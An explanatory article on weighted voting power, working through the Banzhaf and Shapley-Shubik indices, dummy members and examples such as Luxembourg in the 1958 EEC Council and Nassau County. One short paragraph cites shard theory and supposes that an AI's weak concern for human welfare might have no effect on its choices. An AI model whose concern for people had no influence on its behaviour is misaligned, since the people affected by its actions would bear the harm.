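# Voting power indices and when a small-weight member has no influence

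## What is weighted voting, and why can weight mislead?

In weighted voting, some members cast more votes than others on yes-or-no decisions. Shareholders usually get one vote per share, for example, and countries in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) get votes that partly reflect the size of their economies. A proposal passes when the votes in favour reach a set total. A member with three times the votes of another usually does not have exactly three times the influence, and sometimes the true ratio is far from it. Researchers measure members' influence with power indices, the best known of which are the Banzhaf index and the Shapley-Shubik index.

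*Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) starts with a council of three members who hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. No member has a majority alone, but any two members do. The first and second together have 85%, the first and third have 63%, and the second and third have 52%. The first member therefore has no advantage over the third, despite having more than three times as many votes.

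Now suppose the three members hold 52, 45 and 3 votes out of 100, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. The first member can pass or block any proposal alone. The second member, with 45 votes, has no more influence than the third, with 3, because neither can change any outcome. The first member's share is only four percentage points larger than in the earlier council, where all three members had equal power, but it now has complete control.

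### The basic terms

In game theory, a *weighted voting game* is a yes-or-no voting rule in which each member has a weight, and a proposal passes when the weights in favour total at least a *quota* q. The standard notation is [q; w1, ..., wn], where w1 to wn are the members' weights. The first council above is [51; 48, 37, 15] if its members share 100 votes, and the second is [51; 52, 45, 3].

A *coalition* is any set of members who vote yes together. It is *winning* if its total weight reaches the quota and *losing* if not. In [51; 48, 37, 15] the winning coalitions are the three pairs and the full council. Weights are never negative, so adding a member cannot make a winning coalition lose. The *minimal winning coalitions*, those that would lose if any one member left, therefore determine the whole game, as *A toric approach to social choice theory* (2026) notes. In the first council they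 are the three pairs. The second council has only one, the first member alone.

A member is *decisive* when, given how the others vote, its own vote settles the result. Each such case is a *swing*. Suppose the other members who vote yes have s votes in total. Member i, with weight wi, is decisive if s is below the quota but s + wi is not, which means s must fall short of the quota by at most wi.

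In [51; 48, 37, 15], the third member's vote decides the outcome when the other two supply between 36 and 50 votes. They can supply 0, 37, 48 or 85, and two of those four totals fall in that range. The first member's range is wider, from 3 to 50, but it includes no more of the possible totals, since the other two can supply only 0, 15, 37 or 52 votes and again two of the four fall inside.

A *dummy* is a member who is never decisive. In [51; 52, 45, 3], the third member would be decisive only if the others supplied 48 to 50 votes, but they can only supply 0, 45, 52 or 97. The second member has fifteen times the third's weight but is also a dummy, because that member would be decisive only if the others supplied 6 to 50 votes, and they can only supply 0, 3, 52 or 55. Mason and Parsley (2011), in *A Geometric and Combinatorial View of Weighted Voting*, define a dummy equivalently as a member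 who appears in no minimal winning coalition.

A *dictator* is a member whose vote always settles the result alone, which makes every other member a dummy. Mason and Parsley call a member a dictator if its weight reaches the quota. This works if the quota is more than half of all the votes, since the others together then fall short of it, but it can fail with a lower quota. If the 48/37/15 council needed only 40 votes, the first member could pass a proposal alone, but the other two could also pass one over its objection. Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide (2025), in *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes*, avoid the problem by requiring that the only minimal winning coalition be the dictator alone. Such low quotas are unusual, though Napel mentions that some parliaments need less than a majority to set up an inquiry.

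A member has a *veto* if no coalition can win without it. Every dictator has a veto, but a member with a veto may still need help to win. If the 48/37/15 council required 60 votes, the second and third members could no longer win with their combined 52, so every proposal would need the first member's support. The first member would still need one of the others.

With three members and a quota above half the total, only five different games exist, once the members stand in order of weight:

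| Example | Minimal winning coalitions | Position of the members |
|---|---|---|
| [51; 52, 45, 3] | The first member alone | The first is a dictator, the others are dummies |
| [51; 48, 37, 15] | Any two members | All three are equal |
| [60; 48, 37, 15] | The first with either of the others | The first has a veto, the others are equal |
| [70; 48, 37, 15] | The first and second | Both have a veto, the third is a dummy |
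| [90; 48, 37, 15] | All three together | Everyone has a veto |

Any three-member council with such a quota is one of these five, whatever its percentages. The fourth row also shows that a council can have a dummy without having a dictator.

### Different weights, same game

Weight misleads because a member's votes count as a block, in full or not at all. The 48% member cannot put 30 points behind a proposal and hold back 18, and votes beyond the quota have no effect. The weights only sort coalitions into winning and losing ones. Two lists of weights that sort them the same way describe the same game, even if the numbers differ widely.

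Napel gives [50; 49, 48, 2] and [2; 1, 1, 1] as two more ways of writing the 48/37/15 council. In [50; 49, 48, 2], the pairs have 97, 51 and 50 votes, so each pair reaches the 50 needed, but the largest member has only 49. In [2; 1, 1, 1], each member has one vote and two are needed. Any two members therefore win in both games, and a member with 2 votes out of 99 has the same power as a member with one vote out of three. Similarly, Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues open with an example in which members have 4, 2 and 1 votes and 4 are needed to win, which is the same game as [51; 52, 45, 3].

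There are infinitely many ways to assign weights to a fixed number of members, but they produce only a finite number of different games. For six members, Mason and Parsley count 1,171 rules under which the members can be ranked from strongest to weakest, and 60 of those cannot be written with weights. The remaining 1,111 weighted games cover every possible list of six weights with every possible quota. Many changes of weight therefore leave the game the same, though a change of one vote can sometimes move a council from one game to another.

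Weight is still a partial guide to influence. If one member has more votes than another, any coalition that the smaller member could lift to the quota, the larger one could lift too. A member with more votes is therefore never in a worse position than a colleague with fewer. But weights can misrepresent the size of the gap in influence, which can range from no difference at all to one member having all the influence and the other none.

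Reading power from the smallest possible whole-number weights, as in [2; 1, 1, 1], can mislead in larger bodies, although Napel calls the approach tempting. With fewer than eight members, a single smallest set of whole-number weights always exists. With eight or more, it may not, and *On minimum integer representations of weighted games* (2011) describes cases in which the weights with the smallest sum must differ for two members whose positions are identical.

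Some voting rules stated without weights are still weighted games. A resolution of the United Nations Security Council needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members. Napel shows that, if abstentions are ignored, this is the same as giving each permanent member 7 votes and each of the other ten members 1 vote, with a quota of 39. The five permanent members and four others have exactly 39 votes. Without one permanent member, everyone else together has only 38. Seven is the smallest whole number that works, because with 6 votes each the quota would be 34, and four permanent members with all ten others would reach it.

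Other rules cannot be expressed with weights at all. One example from Napel amounts to six members in three pairs, where a proposal passes if both members of at least one pair support it. One pair is A and B, and another is C and D. If the rule had weights, A and B would together reach the quota, and so would C and D, so the total weight of these four members would be at least twice the quota. But A and C together lose, and so do B and D, so the same total would also have to be less than twice the quota, which is impossible.

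The Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote, has a rule that no single list of weights can express. Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, write it as a combination of three weighted games. A proposal passes if at least 15 of the 27 states support it and those states contain at least 65% of the EU's population, or if at least 24 states support it, regardless of population. A member can still be decisive or a dummy under such a rule, because those terms depend only on which coalitions win.

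### Where the analysis applies

Councils of states are the most common subject of voting power studies. In the IMF's Board of Governors, which has 191 members, the United States has 16.49% of the votes and Japan has 6.14%. In *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, Petróczy (2025) calculates that the United States has 23.26% of the power and Japan 5.54% when half the votes are enough to pass a decision. These figures use the normalised Banzhaf index, which is based on how often each member is decisive. Much of the IMF's daily business goes to a smaller Executive Board, where countries formally vote in blocks and one director casts all of a block's votes.

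In parliaments, weights come from party discipline. If all of a party's representatives vote together, the party acts as one member whose weight is its number of seats. *A Look at Power* gives the example [65; 47, 46, 17, 16, 2], in which the smallest party has 2 of the 128 seats. It is decisive in three of the 16 ways the other four parties can vote: when, of those four, only the parties with 47 and 17 seats vote yes, only those with 47 and 16, or only those with 46 and 17. The party with 16 seats is also decisive in three cases out of 16, although it has eight times as many seats as the smallest party.

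Companies fit the model, with shares as weights. So do some local governments, and in the 1960s this became a legal problem in New York. Washington County proposed to give its town supervisors one vote for every 279 residents, up to 15 votes each, and Saratoga County had a similar plan. Both aimed to follow the principle of one person, one vote. Chief Judge Fuld (1967), in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*, held that proportional votes were not enough. A legislator with 60% of the votes would have all the voting power under a simple majority, and a plan would be invalid if a legislator who represented 5% of the population could never cast a decisive vote. The court told the counties to produce valid plans, and said that boards choosing weighted voting must supply computer analyses of each member's power. In dissent, Judge Breitel did not dispute that large blocks carry extra influence. He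 thought anyone could see this without a computer, since the votes are "cast as inseparable aggregates", but he did not think it justified presuming the plans invalid.

The court deliberately asked about power on paper, as most of the research does. *A priori power* is the power that follows from the rule alone, without assuming anything about what members want or who their allies are. Napel concedes that it may help little in predicting a particular vote, where alliances and bargaining skill can outweigh the rule. It is more useful for comparing members' positions under a rule, or for working out who loses when the rule changes. Shapley and Shubik already had this purpose in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), where they warned that a voting system can hide a bias in power that its designers neither intended nor suspected.

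Some researchers have raised a similar question about AI. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's theory that human values are separate influences on decisions, activated by different situations. *Shard Theory* extends the idea to trained AI systems. If an AI's choices do come from several values of unequal strength, a weak one, such as a slight concern for human welfare, might affect its behavior far more than its strength suggests, or not at all.

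## How do the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices measure voting power?

Both indices are based on a member's swings, the cases in which its vote decides the result. The Banzhaf index counts every swing equally. The Shapley-Shubik index gives more weight to swings in which very few or nearly all of the other members vote yes, because it is based on a different assumption about how members come to support a proposal. The two indices often give similar values, although they measure different things.

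Napel compares the two indices using the game [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], which is small enough to work through by hand. Member A has 35 of the 100 votes, B has 20, and C, D and E have 15 each.

### The Banzhaf index

In a game with n members, the formula for member i is:

Banzhaf index of i = (number of i's swings) ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

Each of the other n − 1 members can vote yes or no, which gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible combinations, or 16 when there are five members. The index is the share of these combinations in which i is decisive.

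A is decisive when the other members in favour together have between 16 and 50 votes. The table gives the ranges and swings for all five members.

| Member | Votes the others must supply | Others voting yes in each swing | Swings | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 to 50 | B; BC, BD, BE, CD, CE, DE; BCD, BCE, BDE, CDE | 11 | 11/16 |
| B | 31 to 50 | A; AC, AD, AE; CDE | 5 | 5/16 |
| C | 36 to 50 | AD, AE; BDE | 3 | 3/16 |
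| D | 36 to 50 | AC, AE; BCE | 3 | 3/16 |
| E | 36 to 50 | AC, AD; BCD | 3 | 3/16 |

A has less than twice as many votes as B but more than twice as much power. C has three quarters of B's votes but three fifths of B's power.

The five values add up to 25/16, which is more than 1, because several members can be decisive in the same vote. If only A and B vote yes, for example, either could defeat the proposal by switching. Dividing each value by the total gives the normalised Banzhaf index, which is 11/25 (44%) for A, 5/25 (20%) for B and 3/25 (12%) for each of the others.

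Listing coalitions becomes slow in larger bodies, since each extra member doubles their number. Napel describes a shortcut that Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley applied to the US Electoral College in 1962. To find A's swings, multiply one factor for each other member, with its weight as the exponent:

(1 + x²⁰)(1 + x¹⁵)³ = 1 + 3x¹⁵ + x²⁰ + 3x³⁰ + 3x³⁵ + x⁴⁵ + 3x⁵⁰ + x⁶⁵

The term 3x³⁵ means that three coalitions of the other members have exactly 35 votes. Adding the coefficients for exponents from 16 to 50 gives 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 3 = 11, as in the table. The method saves work whenever many coalitions have the same total weight.

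### The Shapley-Shubik index

The Shapley-Shubik index is based on members joining a coalition one at a time, in random order. The pivotal member is the one who first brings the coalition up to the quota. In the order C, B, A, D, E, the running total goes from 15 to 35 to 70, so A is pivotal. In the order C, D, B, E, A, it goes from 15 to 30 to 50 to 65, so E is pivotal with only 15 votes. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal. Five members can join in 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders.

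There is no need to go through all 120, because a member is pivotal exactly when those who joined before it form one of its swings. If a swing involves s other members, they can join in s! different orders before i, and the remaining members can join in (n − s − 1)! orders after i. The formula is therefore:

Shapley-Shubik index of i = the sum, over all of i's swings, of s!(n − s − 1)! ÷ n!

With five members, each swing with one or three others accounts for 6 orders, and each swing with two others accounts for 4. A swing with no others or with all four would account for 24, but no member in this game has one.

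| Member | Swings with one other | Swings with two others | Swings with three others | Orders in which pivotal | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 6 | 6 × 4 | 4 × 6 | 54 | 54/120 = 9/20 |
| B | 1 × 6 | 3 × 4 | 1 × 6 | 24 | 24/120 = 1/5 |
| C, D and E, each | 0 | 2 × 4 | 1 × 6 | 14 | 14/120 = 7/60 |

Every order has exactly one pivotal member, so the values add up to 1 without rescaling. They are 45% for A, 20% for B and about 11.7% for each of the other three members. A's value is a percentage point higher than on the normalised Banzhaf index, and the values of the three smallest members are slightly lower.

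William Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* describes the Shapley-Shubik index as a member's chance of being the last one added to a minimal winning coalition. This is accurate if everyone has one vote, but with unequal weights the coalition may include a member it does not need. For instance, if A joins after C and B, A and B would have won without C.

### What each index assumes about the other members

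The Banzhaf index is the probability that a member is decisive if every other member flips a fair coin to choose its vote. All 16 combinations are then equally likely, and A's vote settles the result with probability 11/16. Banzhaf (1968) argues in *One Man, 3.312 Votes* that combinations should be treated equally because nobody can say in advance which ones will occur most often. The coin flips represent ignorance about how the members will vote, and their real votes may be far from random.

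Shapley and Shubik meant their random order figuratively. Straffin (1988), in *The Shapley—Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities*, quotes their explanation that the order stands for degrees of support, with the most enthusiastic members first. Napel explains why the pivotal position might be valuable. The pivotal member is the least enthusiastic of those whose support the proposal needs, so it is the one the others most need to win over with concessions.

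The same index also follows from a model without any order, which Napel credits to Straffin. Suppose all members have the same chance p of supporting a given proposal, and p itself is random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Some proposals then appeal to nearly everyone and others to almost no one. For a given p, A's chance of being decisive comes straight from its list of swings:

p(1 − p)³ + 6p²(1 − p)² + 4p³(1 − p)

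The first term is the chance that B votes yes and C, D and E vote no. The second covers the six pairs that could vote yes, and the third covers the four groups of three. At p = 1/2 the expression equals 11/16, the Banzhaf index. Its average over all values of p is 1/20 + 6/30 + 4/20 = 9/20, the Shapley-Shubik index. If the members draw separate values of p instead of sharing one, each is on average equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others, so the result is again the Banzhaf index.

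A shared p makes lopsided votes more common. The chance that all four of the other members vote yes is 1/16 with separate coins but 1/5 with a shared random p, which makes every number of yes votes from zero to four equally likely. This is why the Shapley-Shubik formula gives so much weight to swings that occur when all or none of the other members vote yes.

Machover, in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, accepts that Straffin's model justifies the index as a measure of influence, but not of a priori influence. In his view, the model treats the members as clones of each other, which is an assumption about them that doesn't follow from the rule. The objection is strong if the aim is to assume nothing beyond the rule. But the coin-flip model has a similar weakness, since independence is also an assumption about the members, though a more neutral one.

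Napel describes another model in which each member has a favourite point on a scale, such as a level of spending, rather than just a yes-or-no preference. The favourites are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under simple majority, the middle member, counting by weight, is the only one whose favourite no alternative can defeat. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is its chance of being that middle member. In the five-member game, A would get exactly its preferred policy 45% of the time.

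### Which conditions single out each index?

A different way to justify an index is to list conditions, or axioms, that any reasonable measure should meet, and then prove that only one measure meets them all. Dubey and Shapley (1979), in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, did this for the Banzhaf index. As Napel sets out the result, it needs four conditions:

- Members' names make no difference, only their positions under the rule.
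- A dummy gets zero.
- Take any two rules for the same members. Form a stricter rule, under which a proposal passes only if both original rules would pass it, and a looser rule, under which it passes if at least one would. A member's values under the two original rules must have the same sum as its values under the stricter and looser rules. This is the *transfer* condition.
- The members' values add up to the total number of swings divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹.

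Pradeep Dubey proved in 1975 that if the values must instead add up to 1, and the other three conditions stay the same, Shapley-Shubik is the only possible index.

A small example shows how the conditions determine the values. Suppose one rule requires A and B to agree, with C a dummy, and another requires A and C to agree, with B a dummy. By the first two conditions, the dummy has zero under each rule and the other two members have equal values, which are 1/2 each on both indices. If both rules must be met, all three members have to agree, and each has 1/3 on the Shapley-Shubik index and 1/4 on the Banzhaf index. If meeting either rule is enough, A and at least one other member have to agree, which is the same game as [60; 48, 37, 15]. By the transfer condition, A's Shapley-Shubik value in that game must be 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and its Banzhaf value 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4. Counting directly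 gives the same values, because A is pivotal in every order except the two in which it comes first, and decisive unless both others vote no. Every rule can be built from its minimal winning coalitions in this way, so the conditions determine every member's value under any rule.

Transfer is the hardest condition to defend. *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index* (Haimanko, 2025) gives an equivalent version that is easier to judge. When a rule change turns some losing coalitions into winning ones, the effect on each member's power must depend only on which coalitions those are.

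In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, Shapley and Shubik originally claimed that any scheme other than their index would conflict with either equal treatment of equal positions or additivity. By additivity they meant that a system of two independent parts should give the same power as the parts evaluated separately. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, point out that this claim is false. The proof that Shapley and Shubik cited concerns a wider class of games, in which coalitions can be worth any amount. Adding two games from that class gives another game in the class, but when two yes-or-no voting rules are added, a coalition that wins under both has a value of 2, so the result is no longer a voting rule. Dubey's transfer condition solved this problem, though Felsenthal and Machover do not find it compelling for a measure of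 power.

Later work has looked for axioms with a plainer meaning. *Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices revisited* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2001) characterises the two indices with lists of axioms that differ in only one. For Shapley-Shubik, Haimanko reports, that axiom requires that when a minimal winning coalition stops winning, its members' total loss of power equals everyone else's total gain. For example, if A and B can no longer win as a pair under simple majority with three members, their Shapley-Shubik values fall from 1/3 to 1/6 each and C's rises from 1/3 to 2/3, so the total loss and the gain are both 1/3. On the Banzhaf index, A and B each fall from 1/2 to 1/4 while C rises from 1/2 to 3/4, so the total loss of 1/2 is twice the gain of 1/4.

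Haimanko does not assume that the values add up to 1. His main condition is that a member's power equals its average power after one member, chosen at random, becomes inactive. Under simple majority among three, the two remaining members would both have to agree, so each would have 1/2. A given member is inactive in one of the three cases and active in two, so its average is 1/3. This matches its Shapley-Shubik value in the full game but not its Banzhaf value of 1/2. Together with transfer and a condition on dummies and dictators, Haimanko's condition leaves only the Shapley-Shubik index, even if it holds for just some games. He presents it as a natural requirement for a measure of influence, but that is debatable. The Banzhaf value is 1/2 here because a member is decisive whenever the other two disagree, which happens half the time, and it is not clear why this should equal an average over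 smaller councils.

### Why the normalised Banzhaf index cannot compare rules

Normalised values show how members compare under a single rule. They can mislead when the rule changes, because total power also changes and the rescaling hides this.

Felsenthal and Machover compare [3; 1, 1, 1, 0] with [3; 1, 1, 1, 1]. Under the first rule, the first three members must all agree and the fourth is a dummy. The first member is decisive only if the second and third both vote yes, so its Banzhaf index, the chance that it is decisive, is 1/4. Under the second rule, any three of the four members can pass a proposal. The first member is now decisive when exactly two of the others vote yes, which happens in 3 of 8 cases, so its index rises to 3/8. But its normalised index falls from 1/3 to 1/4, because the fourth member now has power too.

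A member's normalised index can fall when the member takes over another's votes, as if it had lost power. In [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], the largest member has a Banzhaf index of 33/64 and a normalised value of 11/23, or about 47.8%. If it takes over one of the single votes, the game becomes [11; 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1]. Its Banzhaf index rises to 34/64, but its normalised value falls to 17/36, or about 47.2%. In 1995, Felsenthal and Machover thought such cases disqualified the Banzhaf index. Three years later they concluded that the mistake was to read a relative share as an amount of power.

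The mistake is easy to make with real institutions. When Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, Ireland's normalised value in the Council of Ministers rose. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, show that all ten existing members lost power, though Ireland lost less than most. Dubey and Shapley had warned in 1979 that the rescaling was "not as innocent as it seems", but most users of the index ignored the warning.

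The Shapley-Shubik index has the same limitation, since its values always add up to 1. In a seven-member council where everyone has one vote, each member gets 1/7 whether the rule is simple majority or unanimity. Machover gives the Banzhaf values as 5/16 under majority and only 1/64 under unanimity, where a member is decisive only if all six others vote yes.

Absolute Banzhaf values can be used to compare voting rules, but Felsenthal and Machover warn against adding them. In the five-member game, C, D and E have 3/16 each, or 9/16 in total. If the three always voted together, the game would become [51; 35, 20, 45], in which any two members win, and the new block would have a Banzhaf index of only 1/2.

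### Several inventions of the same measure

Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, made the earliest known attempt to measure voting power. He worried that large states would have too much power in the House of Representatives if each state's members voted as a block, and he set out a rough way to calculate that power in a pamphlet the following year. Felsenthal and Machover later checked his case and found that the states' power would have been almost exactly proportional to their seats.

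Lionel Penrose published the first scientific treatment of voting power in 1946, with the new United Nations in mind. He measured power by how far a voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half, which equals half the Banzhaf index. In 1952 he doubled the measure, making it identical to the Banzhaf index. Penrose also proposed that in an assembly where each delegate represents a country, a delegate's power should be proportional to the square root of the country's population. If people vote at random, one person's chance of being decisive in a large country shrinks with the square root of its population, so a country with four times as many people needs twice the power in the assembly to compensate.

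Researchers on voting hardly mentioned Penrose again until the late 1990s. Shapley and Shubik therefore seemed to have founded the subject in 1954, and their approach shaped how people read all later work. Their index applies the *Shapley value*, a formula Shapley devised in 1953 to calculate what each player can expect from a game in which groups cooperate and divide their gains.

John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, became interested in the problem through court rulings on equal representation. In 1965 he proposed counting the situations in which a legislator could change the outcome. By 1968 he described voting power as a fraction of all possible combinations, which is the same measure as Penrose's. He filed a brief in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*, and the New York court that demanded computer analyses in that case took its definition of voting power from him. His followers later introduced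 the normalised version.

Others developed measures similar to the Banzhaf index. In 1969, Douglas Rae proposed a measure of how often a voter gets its way. James Coleman, a sociologist, developed separate measures of the power to start and to prevent action. His *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968) counts each set of yes voters once, whatever order they vote in. In 1980, Brian Barry dismissed the Banzhaf index as "a mere gimmick" and then proposed a measure that equals half of it.

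Felsenthal and Machover argue that this repetition wasted effort and also caused a misunderstanding. Because Penrose's work had been forgotten, people mistook the Banzhaf index for a variant of the Shapley-Shubik index that ignores the order of voting. *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* lists this among several widespread myths, along with the idea that both indices measure the same thing in slightly different ways.

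### Influence or a share of a prize?

In 1998, Felsenthal, Machover and William Zwicker separated two meanings of voting power, which they called *I-power* and *P-power*. I-power is a member's influence over whether a proposal passes. P-power is the share a member can expect of a fixed prize that the winners divide.

Measuring power as influence makes sense when members vote on the merits of a proposal. A new law or a sanctions resolution affects the losing side as well as the winning side, and its result cannot be divided among members. Members do not have to bargain, and the ballot can be secret. The prize model requires members to want to be on the winning side for a share of the gains. They must agree beforehand how to divide those gains, and the vote must be open so that they can tell who kept the agreement.

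Coleman objected in 1971 that most votes do not involve "a division of the spoils among the winners". Members usually vote on whether the body will take some action, and the action has the same consequences however they voted. He allowed for exceptions, such as a party convention where the eventual candidate can reward the delegations that backed him.

The Banzhaf index measures influence as the probability that a member's vote will change the result if nothing is known about the others. Felsenthal and Machover regard it as the only serious candidate for measuring influence. The Shapley-Shubik index is their best candidate for measuring P-power, a member's expected share of the prize, but they doubt that it does this well. There is no convincing general theory of how more than two players would bargain, so the case for the index depends on whether one accepts Shapley's axioms for dividing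 gains. They suggest that researchers may have to give up on a consistent measure of P-power.

Evidence from real voting bodies is scarce. Felsenthal and Machover cite a study by Dennis Leech of large companies with a few big shareholders and many small ones. For the big shareholders, the Banzhaf index matched expert opinion of their power much better than the Shapley-Shubik index did. This supports the Banzhaf index, but only for one type of voting body.

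Napel is less strict about which index to use. He borrows the game theorist Robert Aumann's comparison of different solutions to a game with different kinds of map, each of which shows some features at the expense of others. His example of policies on a scale also blurs the division between influence and prizes, because in that setting the Shapley-Shubik index measures influence over what a proposal contains. The choice of index can affect how institutions are designed. If people within a country tend to think alike and their delegates settle on a point along a scale, equal influence for every citizen requires delegates' Shapley-Shubik values to be proportional to population. A country with four times the population would then need four times the power, rather than twice the power as under Penrose's rule.

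The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices are by far the most widely used, but researchers have proposed many others, including some that count only minimal winning coalitions and some that model bargaining directly.

### Where the two indices always agree

In a weighted game, both indices rank the members in the same order, and neither gives a member a lower value than one with fewer votes.

The two indices can rank members differently when weights cannot express the voting rule. In an example that Napel takes from Straffin, a proposal needs the approval of two committees. The first has four members with one vote each and needs two votes to approve. The second has a chair with two votes and three ordinary members with one vote each, and needs three. Members of the first committee have a Banzhaf index of 3/16, slightly more than the 11/64 of the second committee's ordinary members. The Shapley-Shubik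 index reverses the order, giving about 0.093 to the former and 0.105 to the latter. Replacing a member of either group with one from the other can change whether a coalition wins, so the rule itself does not determine who is stronger.

Both indices give zero to exactly the same members, in weighted games and under every other yes-or-no rule. Each index is a sum over a member's swings, and every swing adds a positive amount, so a member gets zero on both exactly when it has no swings. With five members, a single swing adds 1/16 to the Banzhaf index and at least 1/30 to the Shapley-Shubik index. In [51; 52, 45, 3], for example, both indices give 1 to the first member and 0 to the other two. Whether a member has any influence therefore depends only on which coalitions win, not on coin flips, random orders or the nature of the prize.

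## When does a member with votes have no influence at all?

A member has no influence if its votes can never make up the difference between a losing total and the quota. In symbols:

Member i, with weight wi, is a dummy, meaning its vote can never change the outcome, if and only if no set of the other members has a total weight of at least q − wi but less than the quota q.

This follows from the condition for a swing. Member i is decisive when the total weight of the others who vote yes is at least q − wi but less than q. If some set of the others has such a total, i is decisive when exactly that set votes yes, so i is not a dummy. If no set does, i is never decisive and is therefore a dummy.

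When weights are whole numbers, a member with wi votes is decisive if the votes of the others in a coalition add up to one of the wi whole numbers just below the quota. There are three such totals for a member with 3 votes and twenty for a member with 20. A member is a dummy if the others cannot form any of these totals. Even a member with many votes can be a dummy if the gap between the totals the others can form is wide enough. In [51; 52, 45, 3], the second member is decisive only if the others' total is from 6 to 50, but the others can form only 0, 3, 52 and 55.

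If a member is a dummy, so is every member with the same number of votes or fewer, because a member with more votes is never in a worse position. Dummies also cannot gain influence by voting together. If they leave a winning coalition one at a time, no single departure makes it lose, so it still wins when they have all gone.

This gives a quick test by hand. Member i is a dummy exactly when i and all the members with no more votes than i cannot together bring any losing coalition of larger members up to the quota. If i is a dummy, so are the others in this group, and adding dummies to a losing coalition never makes it win. If i is not a dummy, it has a swing, and the larger members in that swing lose without the group but reach the quota with it.

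A dummy cannot gain power by splitting its votes between two identities, as a participant in an anonymous online system might. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014) proved in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* that such a split can at most double a member's share of power on either the Shapley-Shubik or the normalised Banzhaf index, so a share of zero stays at zero. But a split can create a dummy. Suppose the third member of [51; 48, 37, 15] gives one vote to a newcomer, which makes the game [51; 48, 37, 14, 1]. The newcomer is a dummy because its vote matters only when some of the others have exactly 50 votes between them, and the nearest totals they can form are 48 and 51.

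### Luxembourg in 1958

The European Economic Community, a forerunner of the European Union, began in 1958 with six members. In its Council of Ministers, France, West Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. Under the main voting rule, a proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes, which makes the game [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1].

Luxembourg could be decisive only if the other members supplied exactly 11 votes. Each of them had an even number of votes, so their votes could never add up to 11. Luxembourg was therefore a dummy, and Felsenthal and Machover note that it remained one until 1972.

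The table lists the number of swings. Luxembourg's vote makes no difference, so each combination of the other states counts twice, once with Luxembourg in favour and once with it against.

| Member | Votes the others must supply | Combinations in which it is decisive, ignoring Luxembourg | Swings | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany or Italy | 8 to 11 | The other two large states, alone or with one of Belgium and the Netherlands (3 ways); one other large state with both Belgium and the Netherlands (2 ways) | 10 | 10/32 = 5/16 |
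| Belgium or the Netherlands | 10 or 11 | Two large states and the other of this pair (3 ways) | 6 | 6/32 = 3/16 |
| Luxembourg | 11 | None | 0 | 0 |

Luxembourg had a quarter as many votes as France and half as many as Belgium, but no voting power. This was because the other members' vote counts and the quota all happened to be even, not because Luxembourg was small. With a quota of 11 or 13, its one vote would sometimes have been decisive.

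A dummy may not notice from the results that it has no influence, because it still gets its way half the time if everyone votes at random. Of the 64 ways six states can vote yes or no, Felsenthal and Machover count 32 in which the outcome matches Luxembourg's vote, compared with 42 for France and 38 for Belgium.

Felsenthal and Machover also describe a way to put a price on a vote. Suppose someone will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and knows nothing about how the members will vote. The most this person should pay for a member's vote on the proposal is that member's Banzhaf index times £1 million. In the 1958 Council, France's vote would be worth £312,500, Belgium's £187,500, and Luxembourg's nothing.

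### How Luxembourg gained influence

Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom joined the Community in 1973, and the Council adopted new weights. The four largest states now had 10 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 5 each, Denmark and Ireland 3 each, and Luxembourg 2. A proposal needed 41 of the 58 votes. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%, but it was no longer a dummy.

To be decisive, Luxembourg now needed the others to supply 39 or 40 votes. They can form 40 in five ways:

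- The four largest states vote yes and the others vote no (1 way).
- Three of the four largest vote yes with Belgium and the Netherlands, and the others vote no (4 ways).

No combination of the other eight states' votes comes to 39. Luxembourg was therefore decisive in 5 of the 256 ways those states could vote, a Banzhaf index of about 2%. Its second vote added nothing to its influence, because the proposal was only one vote short in all five cases.

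Luxembourg gained power again in the enlargements of 1981 and 1995. In 2003, Felsenthal and Machover found no other state whose power had risen when the Community grew, and they attributed Luxembourg's gains mostly to blunders in allocating weights.

A dummy can also gain influence without new members or any change in its own weight. If Belgium had had 3 votes in 1958 instead of 2, with the quota still at 12, Belgium and any two of the large states would have had 11 votes. Luxembourg would then have been decisive in 3 of 32 cases.

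### Nassau County, New York

The best-known American example of dummies is the six-member Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, on Long Island. In the usual textbook account, a motion needed 58 votes to pass in 1964, and the town of Hempstead's two supervisors had 31 votes each, the town of Oyster Bay's had 28, the town of North Hempstead's had 21, and those of the cities of Long Beach and Glen Cove had 2 each.

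The three largest members had 31, 31 and 28 votes. Any two of them had at least 59 votes, enough to pass a proposal. One of them with all three smaller members had at most 31 + 21 + 2 + 2 = 56 votes, which was not enough. Each of the three largest members therefore had a Banzhaf index of 1/2, and the other three were dummies. North Hempstead had 21 of the 115 votes, or 18%, and Glen Cove had 2, but neither had any influence.

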